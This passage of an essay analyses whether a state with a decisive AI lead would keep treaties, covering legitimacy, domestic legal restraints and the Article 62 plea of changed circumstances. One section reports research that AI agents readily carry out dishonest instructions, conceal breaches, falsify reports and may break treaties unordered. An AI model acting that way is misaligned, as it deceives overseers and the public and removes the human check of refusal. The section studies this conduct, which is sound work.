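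Another American political scientist, Martha Finnemore, is more concerned with this missing help. In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, Finnemore (2008) asks why a sole great power often fails to get its way. She argues that such a state needs legitimacy to use its power effectively, but only others can grant it, so seeking their approval gives them some of the power. A common way to get approval is to work through institutions and laws, which then develop their own procedures that the leader finds hard to control.

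The dispute over the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, fits parts of both accounts. The United States wanted to keep its citizens out of the court's reach. Brooks and Wohlforth report that it persuaded more than 75 countries to promise not to hand over Americans without US consent. About 45 refused, and roughly half of those lost American military aid. More than 100 states joined the court anyway. American pressure weakened the new court but did not destroy it, and US support for war crimes tribunals for other countries made the American objections harder to defend.

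Finnemore argues that unrestrained hypocrisy erodes a sole great power's legitimacy, but that a judicious amount helps it combine its ideals with its interests. An essay she later wrote with Henry Farrell, excerpted in Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013), calls hypocrisy central to Washington's ability to win acceptance for its actions. A leading state that followed this logic would seldom renounce a treaty outright. It would keep most of its commitments and stretch the meaning of the inconvenient ones while insisting that it respected the law.

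Both sides of the exchange studied a state that was dominant but far from self-sufficient. By the end of the 1990s, the United States accounted for roughly 80 percent of the world's military research and development spending, as Ikenberry noted, but it still relied on foreign bases, markets and police forces. A state that relied less on these would have less need for other countries' approval, so legitimacy would probably constrain it even less than Brooks and Wohlforth found. But the Bush administration kept most American treaties, above all in trade. A leading state that abandoned its commitments wholesale might provoke a much stronger reaction than the United States faced after 2003.

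### What AI might not make cheap

Hurd points out that coercion works badly for tasks that need creativity or enthusiasm. A government under threat may sign what the leading state proposes and then do the minimum. The cost-of-rule model leaves this out because it treats forced and willing compliance as equally useful.

Suppose instead that a willing state is worth v billion dollars a year more to the leader than a coerced one. In the example, legitimacy wins over 50 states, so it is now worth

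50 × (k + v)

If compelling each state costs $1 billion, legitimacy is worth its $200 billion price if v is more than 3. The case for legitimacy would then depend mainly on how much the leader valued other countries' initiative. AI could reduce that value too, by doing the research and administration that the leader had relied on foreigners for.

Honest information may be harder to replace. A government that fears the leading state has reason to hide an accident in one of its AI laboratories, or an outbreak of disease, until it can no longer contain the problem. Surveillance can record what officials write and where they go, but it is worse at uncovering what they have chosen not to investigate. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a related "dictator's dilemma," in which the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn about what they really think. Better AI would reduce this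 problem but not necessarily eliminate it.

Leaders may also care about how they rule. Patell and Guest argue that a United States that ruled the world as a tyrant would give up the chance to simply outgrow its rivals and be admired for its prosperity. They think this loss could be significant but is probably too small by itself to make a promise of restraint credible. The wish to be admired would also protect some promises better than others. An American government that conquered its neighbours would look like a tyrant, but one that kept all 10,000 units from the sharing treaty, left China alone and gave away 50 units in aid might still look generous to most of the world.

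Finally, military force doesn't determine who should command it next. When an army declares its loyalty to the constitution in a political crisis, it helps decide which rival claimant will govern. Autonomous weapons that obeyed whoever held the access codes couldn't settle a dispute over who was entitled to the codes. The rulers of a dominant state would therefore have a strong reason to maintain their legitimacy among their own officials and citizens. But this would give them little reason to keep promises to foreigners unless those officials and citizens regarded the promises as part of their own law.

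## The view that law would hold from within the state

Officials and citizens regard some international promises as part of their own law. A leader who breaks one of these has to deal with judges, civil servants and voters at home, however weak other countries have become. Domestic law and habit are therefore the reasons to comply that are most likely to survive a decisive AI lead. But they protect old rules much better than new ones, and they depend on people whom AI might replace.

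### How an international rule becomes a domestic one

Koh divides the process into interaction, interpretation and internalization. First, someone challenges a government's conduct in a court, a parliament or a negotiation, which forces a decision about what the rule means. The government then writes that interpretation into its statutes, budgets or procedures, and later officials follow it without reopening the question.

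One of Koh's examples is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have let it test missile defences in space. The Soviet Union objected, and so did leading senators and several of the treaty's American negotiators, who said the Senate had approved a stricter agreement. Congress, which controlled the money, refused to pay for tests that the stricter reading ruled out, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading.

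In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how rules spread from state to state. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once about a third of states have accepted the rule, many others join quickly, largely because they want approval. In the last stage, people take the rule for granted. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. The United States, Russia and China never joined, so a rule can spread widely without reaching the states most likely to lead in AI.

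A government may also copy a rule from the states around it because it wants to fit in, without being forced or persuaded. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, two American legal scholars, call this acculturation in *How to Influence States* (2004). Finnemore had found an example in the science ministries that many countries, including some with few scientists, set up after UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, promoted them.

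Acculturation depends on which states a government considers its peers. A state far ahead of the others might no longer care whether it resembled them. It could keep the rules it had already absorbed but would have less reason to absorb new ones, such as a treaty on sharing the gains from AI.

### What a breach costs a law-abiding state

Some countries treat respect for law as part of their national character. Germany's constitution, adopted in West Germany in 1949, gives the general rules of international law priority over ordinary statutes. A state that sees itself this way counts breaking international law as a loss, even when nobody can punish it.

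The earlier model of cooperation can include such a loss. In one of its cases, where T was 5, R was 3 and P was 3.5, the leading state did better alone and no amount of patience would make it comply. Now let i be what the breach costs the state each year in self-respect and quarrels at home, for as long as the breach lasts. The state keeps the agreement if

i ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) + δ(P − R)

With δ at 0.95, the right-hand side is about 0.58, so an internal cost equal to a fifth of what the agreement yields each year is enough.

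An internal deterrent such as shame also avoids much of the power shift problem, because shame need not weaken as the state grows richer. If the United States valued each doubling of its resources equally, as in Forethought's example, keeping 10,000 units instead of 5,000 would be worth no more to it than going from 10 units to 20 today. The temptation to break the commitment would still be much greater than with any ordinary treaty.

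The type shift problem is more serious for this view. The internal consequences of breaking a treaty deter a government only if it feels them, or if other people in the state can make it feel them. A new president who thinks treaties are a trick played on his country will not lose any self-respect by breaking one.

### The officials who apply the law

When leaders do not care about a rule, other people inside the state have to uphold it. Legal advisers can tell ministers that a plan is unlawful, and military lawyers can object to a target. Courts can strike down a policy and legislators can refuse to fund it. Officials who have lost the argument can resign, refuse an order or go to the press.

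Many of these people took part in the American dispute over torture after the attacks of September 2001. In 2002, lawyers at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the whole executive branch, defined torture so narrowly that the CIA could use waterboarding. They were interpreting a statute that Congress had passed to carry out the UN Convention against Torture, so the government's own lawyers found a way around a treaty that had already become domestic law.

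Other officials resisted. Alberto Mora, the Navy's senior civilian lawyer, and several top military lawyers protested against harsh interrogations at Guantánamo Bay. In January 2004 a soldier named Joseph Darby gave army investigators photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. That summer Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, withdrew the 2002 opinion because he considered its reasoning unsound. Goldsmith and Eric Posner had argued that states follow international law when it suits them. Congress banned cruel treatment of detainees in 2005, and in 2006 the Supreme Court held that the military tribunals at Guantánamo violated both American military law and the Geneva Conventions.

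Foreign governments complained throughout, but none could have forced the United States to change course, so this episode is the best evidence that law can restrain a dominant state from within. It also shows how slowly the restraint works, since the CIA had finished waterboarding prisoners before most of these events. Congress authorised new tribunals less than four months after the Court's ruling. Few of those responsible faced personal consequences. *Strategies of Contestation*, a study of how governments answer accusations of lawbreaking, notes that the Obama administration declined to prosecute the interrogators while arguing that this did not morally exonerate them.

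Lawyers can justify a government's actions as well as restrain them. Koh himself became the State Department's legal adviser, and in 2011 he told the Senate that American air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities." If they had, a domestic statute, the War Powers Resolution, would have required the president to end them after 60 days unless Congress approved them. Part of his argument was that the operation exposed few American troops to danger. A government that fought with autonomous weapons could make the same argument about a much larger war.

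Patell and Guest find a similar gap in a 2014 bill that would have required presidents to consult Congress before significant conflicts. The bill defined these as combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Congress never passed the bill, and the existing rules on covert action also have gaps. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders, so most of the legislators who might object would not know about the action.

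Much also depends on which state takes the lead. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, although the United States remains bound to its treaty partners. In China the Communist Party controls the courts, so judges are unlikely to enforce a treaty against the leadership. Chinese officials may still follow some rules out of habit, but would find it much harder to defend them in public.

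### Whether voters care

Elected leaders might keep a treaty because voters would punish them for breaking it. Political scientists test this with survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story and compare their answers. Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, ran such an experiment in two national surveys of Americans. Respondents supported torture less when they learned that it would violate an international agreement, and the effect was strongest where the pressure to use torture was greatest.

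Other results from the same experiment are less encouraging for this view. Making the agreement formally binding had little effect. Precise rules and third-party enforcement had more, but a decisive AI lead would tend to remove that enforcement.

The best-known experiment on the laws of war found that most Americans would accept an extreme violation of them. *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (Stanford News, 2017) describes the experiment, in which Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave a representative sample an invented news story in July 2015. In the story, Iran has attacked an American warship and Congress has declared war. The president can either order a march on Tehran that would kill many American soldiers or destroy an Iranian city with a nuclear weapon to try to end the war.

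*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a summary from Stanford's security research centre, CISAC, reports that 60 percent of Americans surveyed approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians when 20,000 American lives were at stake. The same share approved when the strike would kill 2 million. For a conventional bombing raid that would kill 100,000, support was 67 percent. Sagan and Valentino, quoted in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, concluded that most of the public "has not internalized" either a nuclear taboo or a strong norm against killing civilians.

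In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated a key part of the study and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They suspected that the forced choice between two terrible options had inflated approval. When they let respondents say in their own words what they would do, most chose negotiation, withdrawal or attacks on military targets. UMass Amherst reports that more than 80 percent agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack. Respondents who had to think about law and ethics first were much less likely to approve of destroying the city.

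This reply is persuasive about what Americans would prefer, but a president may not have a better option to offer them. The reply also suggests that law influences voters mainly when somebody brings it up. In a companion study, *Breaking Bad?*, Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen reversed the order of the questions. People who had just considered the bombing scenario were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal. A government that made the case for an attack before anyone mentioned the law might therefore change what the public thought the law was.

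*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans on the trade-off between soldiers' and civilians' lives. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected number of American military deaths rose. Some who were appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians supported it as a lesser evil when the alternative was an attack that would kill millions.

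An AI lead could weaken this pressure. If machines did the fighting, a president could not ask voters to choose between the lives of 20,000 American soldiers and those of people in a foreign city. But voters might pay less attention to a war in which no Americans were dying, so a leader who broke the laws of war would have less to fear from them.

Some of the domestic pressure to comply may come indirectly from foreign power. *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019), which used experiments in South Korea and the United States, found that people worry about a breach in one area partly because it could damage their country's reputation in others. Voters who realised that their country no longer needed a good reputation might stop insisting on one.

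Surveys are also limited as evidence of what a government would do. Respondents lose nothing by giving a principled answer, and the researcher makes sure they know the relevant facts. In a real dispute, the government might keep the breach secret or insist that no law applied, and voters who disapproved might still re-elect it because of the economy. Torture and the bombing of cities also repel many people whatever the law says, whereas breaking a promise to give China half the gains from AI would provoke no such revulsion.

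### When AI agents replace officials

So far, the state's internal restraints have depended on people who can say no. A government with a large AI lead would have many ways to do without them. Maas and Olasunkanmi, in *Treaty-Following AI*, consider AI agents that are loyal to the government but indifferent to law, and give five reasons why such agents would break treaties more readily than human officials do:

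- Many treaties forbid things that at least some officials would hate to do, and an obedient agent has no such scruples.
- The agent is less likely to leak. It also has less reason to worry that other agents will, so they can share information about a breach more freely.
- Foreign sanctions, travel bans and international criminal trials do not deter it.
- It has no career to lose and no prison sentence to fear if a later government takes a different view.
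- It may be better at concealing what it did and who gave the order.

The points about punishment probably matter least for a dominant state, which could shield its human officials from foreign courts. The American interrogators also escaped prosecution at home. Losing officials who have scruples or leak information is more serious, because the torture dispute depended on people like Mora and Darby.

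Maas and Olasunkanmi add that an agent might break a treaty without being ordered to, because it judged that the breach would benefit its government. Other states could not easily tell such a breach from one the government intended, and might assume it was intended. A government that meant to comply would then have more difficulty proving it.

They support the argument with experiments on cheating. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report the results of ten die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

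| How participants reported the rolls | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, produced almost the same figures. The dial allowed participants to profit from lies without spelling them out. A minister could do something similar by telling an AI system to meet the country's treaty obligations at the lowest possible cost. If the system then falsified an inspection report, the minister could say that nobody had asked for that.

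Köbis and colleagues next tested explicit requests. They had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, then gave instructions to four AI models and to 975 other people, who were paid to carry them out. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98 percent. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a task in which participants could evade a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, humans carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the fully dishonest requests, and the AI models roughly 60 to 95 percent.

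In the die-roll task, people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked other people to, and the main difference was that the machines carried out the requests. Explicit prohibitions helped most when the researchers attached them to each request. A general reminder about fairness helped much less with the three newer models.

The stakes were a few cents, and the four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how a government's AI agents would behave today. The experiments are better evidence that human subordinates resist more than their superiors might like, even when they lose money by it. They also show that an AI system's obedience depends heavily on how it is configured. Developers could design agents to refuse unlawful orders, but a government that wanted to break a treaty would have a reason not to use such agents.

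Suppose a breach of international law needs the help of ten officials, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing or leaking. The chance that none of them does is only 35 percent. If AI agents that never refuse or leak replace eight of the ten, it rises to 81 percent. Real officials are less independent than this, because leaders promote people who agree with them and dismiss those who don't. But copies of a single AI model are even more alike, so if one copy accepts an order, the others probably will too. Whether the state obeyed the law would then depend largely on the few people who controlled the model.

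AI agents could improve compliance in other ways. Some breaches are honest administrative failures, as the managerial school argued, and a competent agent would make fewer of them. Köbis and colleagues also note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. Those records could help a court or legislature that could demand them, but they would be of little use if the government controlled them and nobody outside knew what to ask for.

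### How power can wear a rule down

Even without AI agents, people can stop taking a rule for granted. The political scientist Ryder McKeown argued in *Norm Regress* (2009) that the American ban on torture went through the norm life cycle in reverse. Officials first challenged the ban in secret and then defended their position openly, and torture, which few had thought worth discussing, became an ordinary subject of political debate. No other state matched the United States in power, but Americans were also frightened after the attacks of 2001, so the episode does not show that power alone erodes norms.

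The previous decade points partly the other way. The United States ratified major treaties on civil rights, torture and chemical weapons between 1992 and 1997, just after the Soviet collapse left it without a rival. But it declared that the main provisions of the civil rights and torture treaties would not be directly enforceable in its courts.

Internal restraints are also better at stopping a government from acting than at making it act. An official can help keep a treaty against torture by refusing to torture a prisoner, but when a treaty requires a payment, refusing to release the money helps break it. In the 1990s Congress withheld much of what the United States owed the United Nations, although the UN Charter obliges members to pay their share of the budget. By the UN's count, the debt passed $1 billion. In 1999 Congress agreed to pay most of what it accepted as owed if the UN made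 reforms and reduced the American share of its budget.

The sharing treaty would face the same difficulty on a far larger scale. Under the American constitution, only Congress can authorise spending from the Treasury, so even a president determined to give China its 5,000 units would need legislators to vote for it.

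## The view that it would leave by legal means: fundamental change of circumstances

A president who did not want to ask Congress for the 5,000 units could instead argue that the United States no longer owed them. International law sometimes allows a state to end a treaty without the other side's consent, and a determined government can usually find a lawyer who will say the law allows it in this case. On this view, a state with a decisive AI lead would seldom break a treaty openly, because it could claim that the treaty no longer bound it.

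The state's obvious argument for leaving a treaty legally is a fundamental change of circumstances. This argument comes from an old doctrine, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"), under which a treaty binds only while the conditions behind it last. The doctrine has a poor reputation. Kulaga (2019), in *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?*, quotes a textbook that calls it the "popular plaything" of power politicians from Bismarck to de Gaulle.

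### What Article 62 requires

The modern rule is Article 62 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention. The lawyers who drafted it wanted to keep the doctrine as a safety valve but make it hard to abuse. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, which a UN body of legal experts completed in 1966, set out five conditions, and a state has to meet all of them:

- The change affects circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty.
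- The change is fundamental.
- The parties did not foresee it.
- The original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
- The change radically transforms the extent of what the parties still have to do.

A state cannot use the plea in two cases: when the treaty establishes a boundary, and when the change results from the state's own breach of an obligation to the other parties. For example, a state that secretly exceeded an agreed limit on AI training could not cite the resulting lead as its reason for leaving.

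Other articles narrow the plea further. Under Article 45, a state loses it if, after learning of the change, it behaves as if the treaty were still in force. Article 44 generally lets a state drop some clauses and keep the rest only if the dropped clauses are separable and were not essential to the other side's consent. Article 43 preserves any duty the state also has under customary law, so a state that left a treaty on the laws of war would still be bound by the customary rules.

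### How a state has to make the claim

Under Article 65, a state must notify the other parties in writing of its claim and its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. If nobody objects, it may end the treaty by sending them a formal document, as Article 67 requires. Article 68 lets the state withdraw the notice or document before it takes effect.

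If another party objects, the two sides must look for a peaceful solution. If they find none within 12 months, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to set up a conciliation commission under Article 66. The parties have 60 days to name four conciliators, who have 60 days to choose a fifth, and the commission then has a year to report. A disputed claim could take about 31 months (3 + 12 + 2 + 2 + 12), and neither side would have to accept the commission's advice.

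The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it. Much of Article 62 still binds it as customary law. The International Court of Justice said that much of the article was customary in *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube in which the Convention did not directly apply to the treaty. The court also noted that both parties accepted Articles 65 to 67 as generally reflecting custom. The United States would therefore have to give notice and negotiate in good faith, but it has never agreed to conciliation under Article 66. Neither has China, which joined the Convention in 1997 with a reservation to that article.

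### Russia and the Black Sea

The best-known use of the doctrine predates all these rules. After Russia lost the Crimean War, the Treaty of Paris of 1856 closed the Black Sea to warships and limited Russia to a small force there. On 31 October 1870 the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, sent the other powers a circular renouncing these terms.

In the translation printed in the London Times' *The Treaty of 1856*, Gorchakov wrote that repeated changes to the treaties underlying the balance of power had obliged Russia to reconsider its own position. Russia had disarmed in the Black Sea, but Turkey could keep as many warships as it liked in nearby waters, and Britain and France could gather fleets in the Mediterranean. The Presidential Library's *Russia initiated the repeal of the Black Sea neutralization* quotes his conclusion that the tsar could no longer consider himself bound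 by commitments that limited his supreme rights in the Black Sea.

The timing probably mattered more than the argument. The encyclopedia entry *London, Treaty of (1871)* points out that France, one of the victors of 1856, was losing a war against Prussia. Britain would have had to enforce the treaty without its main ally from the Crimean War.

The powers met in London instead. On 17 January 1871 they declared, with Russia's agreement, that no state can free itself from a treaty or change its terms without the consent of the other parties. Two months later they consented and abolished the restrictions. A critic in the House of Commons (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 March 1871 vol 205 cc894-976*) quoted a Russian ambassador as saying that the conference would of course start from Russia's own declaration that the old arrangement was over.

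Russia thus got what it wanted, and the other powers got a statement of principle in which Russia publicly accepted the rule its circular had broken. That statement had some value, but it did not discourage later attempts. Leonhardsen (2020), in *Pride and Perseverance*, finds that Moscow used the same approach during and after the Second World War to seek new terms in two other treaties, one on the Turkish Straits and one on Norway's Arctic islands of Svalbard, and that all three attempts came during shifts in its relative power. Both later attempts failed. Turkey refused with American support, and Norway would not accept joint control of the islands. The doctrine seems to have helped Moscow only when the other parties were unwilling to resist.

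### What judges have accepted

Judges have been much less receptive to the plea than the diplomats in London were. In 1961 Britain accepted a 12-mile fishing limit around Iceland, and Iceland agreed that either state could take a dispute over any wider limit to the International Court of Justice. Britain did so in 1972, when Iceland announced a 50-mile limit. Iceland stayed away from the hearings but argued in writing that fishing techniques had changed and that its vital interests were at stake. In the *Fisheries Jurisdiction* judgment of 1973, the Court held that a change can release a state from a treaty only if it makes the state's duties essentially different from those it accepted. Better trawlers might threaten Iceland's fish stocks, but the Court found that they had not changed Iceland's duty to let it hear the dispute.

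In the Danube case, the plea rested on a much larger upheaval. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks. Hungary stopped work on most of its share in 1989, and in May 1992 it gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. It cited profound political changes, the project's falling profitability, and new environmental knowledge and law.

In paragraph 104 of its judgment, the International Court of Justice rejected each of these reasons:

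- Political conditions had mattered in 1977, but the treaty was about electricity, floods and shipping, so those conditions were not an essential basis of consent. The same was true of the communist economic system.
- The project might have become less profitable, but not by enough to transform what Hungary had to do.
- The environmental developments were not "completely unforeseen", and the treaty already had articles for dealing with them.

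The Court added that the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases. It held by 11 votes to 4 that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. Few political changes are likely to meet this standard, since the collapse of the Soviet bloc did not.

The plea did succeed in the *Racke* case of 1998. The European Community had suspended a trade agreement with Yugoslavia in 1991, as the country fell into civil war, and a German company that imported Yugoslav wine objected to paying higher duties. The European Court of Justice upheld the suspension because the agreement had depended on peace in Yugoslavia and on institutions able to carry it out. But the court applied a lenient test, asking only whether the Community had made a manifest error in applying the law. It also held that the detailed procedure in Article 65 was not part of customary law, so the Community had not needed to follow it.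 The court was the Community's own, and the courts of a state with an AI lead might be at least as lenient toward that state.

### How governments have used the plea recently

Governments have continued to make the claim outside court. Kulaga collects examples up to 2019 and finds that some states again treat the doctrine as a right to protect their vital interests. In 2016 Russia suspended an agreement with the United States on disposing of weapons-grade plutonium, citing American sanctions and NATO's growing presence near its borders. The United States disputed this, and Russia abandoned the agreement in 2025. In 2017 Denmark used a similar argument to justify a law that would let it turn away asylum seekers in a crisis, despite its arrangements with the European Union. In 2019 the British attorney general told Parliament that a sovereign state could leave a treaty that was no longer compatible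 with its fundamental interests.

Other governments have invoked a fundamental change of circumstances when less was at stake. In 2001 Poland cited its new constitution to end seven agreements on culture and science, most of them with communist or formerly communist states. None of the other states insisted on keeping them, though Cuba thought its agreement had ended for a different reason. Ecuador's constitutional court made the same argument against an investment treaty with Chile, but the president ended that treaty in 2017 under its withdrawal clause.

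The United States has used the doctrine too. In 1941, four months before it entered the Second World War, it suspended a convention limiting how heavily merchant ships could be loaded, because the war had changed the conditions of shipping. In 2023 it suspended the treaty on conventional forces in Europe after Russia withdrew, and said that the withdrawal and the war in Ukraine had fundamentally changed the circumstances.

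India made a more consequential claim in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. It announced that it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 "in abeyance", and in its letter to Pakistan it cited population growth, the need for clean energy and cross-border terrorism. Because India lies upstream, Pakistan has little ability to restrict India's water in return. In June, arbitrators ruled that India's announcement did not end their jurisdiction, and India rejected the ruling.

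In these examples the plea worked smoothly when the other side did not mind losing the treaty. Otherwise it mostly led to a stalemate, which favors the state that can more easily wait.

### Two treaties after an AI breakthrough

The plea's chances would differ greatly between a treaty written with AI in mind and one that predates modern AI. The first column of results below covers the sharing treaty between the United States and China. The second covers an imaginary 2010 treaty, with no withdrawal clause, in which two nuclear powers agreed to hold equal numbers of missiles and build almost no defences against them. In both cases, an AI breakthrough then puts one state far ahead.

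| Condition | Treaty to share the gains from AI | Arms treaty from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| The circumstances existed at signing | Yes: the two states were evenly matched | Yes: each could survive an attack and retaliate |
| The change is fundamental | Yes | Yes, if AI removes one side's ability to retaliate |
| The parties did not foresee it | No | Arguable |
| The circumstances were an essential basis of consent | Arguable | Probably |
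| The change transforms what the parties must do | No | Probably not for the leader, arguably for the weaker state |

The sharing treaty fails the third condition because the parties signed it expecting that one of them would pull ahead. An insurer likewise cannot cancel a fire policy because the house has burned down. The treaty also fails the last condition, because the leader owes the same half it promised.

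The United States might reply that it had expected a lead but not such an enormous one. This argument would probably fail under the Danube judgment. The Court rejected changes that were not completely unforeseen, and a state that agreed to split the winner's gains must have considered that they might be very large.

A treaty to limit AI development would raise the same difficulty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that Article 62 might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. The worry is sensible, but Finke proposes a withdrawal clause to deal with this danger. Parties who adopted the clause for that reason could hardly say later that they had not foreseen the danger.

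The arms treaty is a closer case. Negotiators in 2010 knew that weapons would improve, but few expected AI to threaten a hidden nuclear force. Equal strength was also central to their bargain, whereas communism was only background to the Danube dam treaty. But Kulaga notes that these two conditions are in tension. The circumstances must be closely tied to the treaty's purpose, yet the more obviously the parties relied on them, the harder it is to say that nobody foresaw the change.

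The last condition is the main obstacle for the leader. The leader would now behave very differently without the treaty, but Article 62 is about what a state has to do, and the leader still has to stay under the same limit. The weaker state has a better argument, because that limit now leaves it unable to defend itself.

An earlier draft of the article would have helped the leading state more. Waldock, who was in charge of the drafting, proposed in his *Second report on the law of treaties* (1963) that a change could also be grounds for leaving a treaty if it frustrated the treaty's purpose. Either state could then have argued that a treaty meant to preserve a balance no longer served its purpose once the balance was gone. The final article omits this ground.

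### Whether a state's own rise can count

The leader would also be relying on a change it had caused itself. Waldock wanted to rule out any change a state had caused or substantially contributed to. This would have excluded almost every AI lead, since a state usually gets ahead through its own investment and policies. Article 62 as adopted excludes only changes that result from a breach, so the exception doesn't apply to a state that built its lead lawfully. Kulaga reads the duty of good faith as barring changes a state has caused, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the decision to drop Waldock's broader wording.

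Waldock also proposed to state that a change in a government's policy or motives could never count as a fundamental change of circumstances. The International Law Commission left this out, partly because some members could imagine an alliance that neither side would want after one of them changed allegiance. The Commission thought the five conditions would be enough to prevent abuse. Waldock had also quoted his predecessor's observation that changes in international life rarely make a treaty much harder to carry out, but tend to affect whether a government is willing to do so. An AI lead would affect a government's willingness to keep the sharing promise in the same way.

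The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht wrote in 1933 that in the rare cases where states had broken treaties under cover of the doctrine, their survival had plainly not been at stake. To argue otherwise, one would have to count "every change in the constellation of power" that let a state ignore a burdensome duty with impunity. The danger is that if such changes did count, a treaty would bind a state only while others could enforce it, and the law would permit what realists already expect states to do.

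Older versions of the doctrine did not go that far. The seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius would have released a state only from a treaty that was leading to its ruin. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction*, the Court described the traditional view as covering changes that imperil a state's existence or vital development. A decisive AI lead makes a state safer and richer. The text of Article 62 does not quite exclude a gain in a state's own power, but the rule exists to relieve states of undue burdens, and few judges would regard such a lead as one.

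### Leaving through an "extraordinary events" clause

Many arms treaties include a withdrawal clause that is much easier to use. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either side leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. Finke lists similar clauses in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the START agreements.

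The withdrawing state judges for itself whether the events are serious enough. It does not have to show that the events were unforeseen or that its obligations have changed, and an objection from the other side does not stop the notice period. In December 2001 the United States announced that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because a number of states and other groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction. The withdrawal took effect six months later, and no court reviewed the reasons. Some commentators also regard the announcement as an Article 62 claim, but Kulaga doubts this because its wording closely followed the withdrawal clause.

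A state with an AI lead could leave such a treaty in the same way. It might say that a rival's AI programme threatened its supreme interests, even if it was really leaving because it no longer needed the treaty's protection. Other states could call the explanation dishonest, but they would have trouble showing that the withdrawal was invalid.

Other parties can still dispute a withdrawal if the procedure is questionable. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In 2003 it revived the notice and claimed it had only one more day to wait. Finke notes that many parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and that the United States still accuses North Korea of violating the treaty.

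Clauses like these leave Article 62 a small role. The International Law Commission expected few cases under it because most modern treaties either expire after a short time or let a party leave on notice. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 generally forbids withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then a state must give a year's notice. Under an ordinary exit clause, the United States could give notice as soon as it was ahead and owe only what had already fallen due, so China would do well to insist on a sharing treaty without an easy exit.

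### When no court can decide

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. No judge could rule on an American claim that circumstances had changed unless the sharing treaty gave a court jurisdiction.

The drafters of the Vienna Convention foresaw this problem. Some members of the International Law Commission wanted to send every such dispute to the Court, but others thought governments would never agree. The Commission concluded that if talks deadlocked, each government would have to assess the situation and act in good faith. Either side could also go to the UN, but the United States and China can each veto Security Council action. In practice the leading state would judge its own claim, and China could do little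 if it judged badly.

Even a weak legal argument would be useful to the leader. The Commission expected the doctrine to serve as a "lever" for compromise, and a state can use a notice as a bargaining threat because Article 68 lets it withdraw the notice if it gets better terms. Governments that don't want a quarrel may fail to object, as most of Poland's partners did. At home, the argument gives officials and legislators who dislike breaking the law a reason to accept withdrawal, though it does not always persuade them. Kenya's National Assembly voted in 2013 to leave the International Criminal Court, with supporters citing a fundamental change of circumstances, but the government stayed in.

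The claim also makes it riskier for the other side to respond. Countermeasures are lawful only in response to a breach, so the injured state has to be right about the law. It must also keep its response proportionate. When Hungary refused to build its share of the dams, Czechoslovakia diverted 80 to 90 percent of the Danube's water for its own use. The International Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken the treaty but that Czechoslovakia's response was also unlawful. Countries that would rather stay out of a dispute with a dominant state could cite these uncertainties as a reason to do nothing.

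Making this plea also carries a risk for the leader, because other states could then use the same argument against treaties the leader wants to keep. A leader that could enforce those treaties by itself would not worry much about this. It could declare the promise of 5,000 units void and offer China 50 under a new treaty, much as the powers in London replaced the terms Russia had renounced. China could insist that the old treaty was still in force, but refusing the 50 units would not help it get the 5,000.

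## How far an AI lead would free a state from needing others

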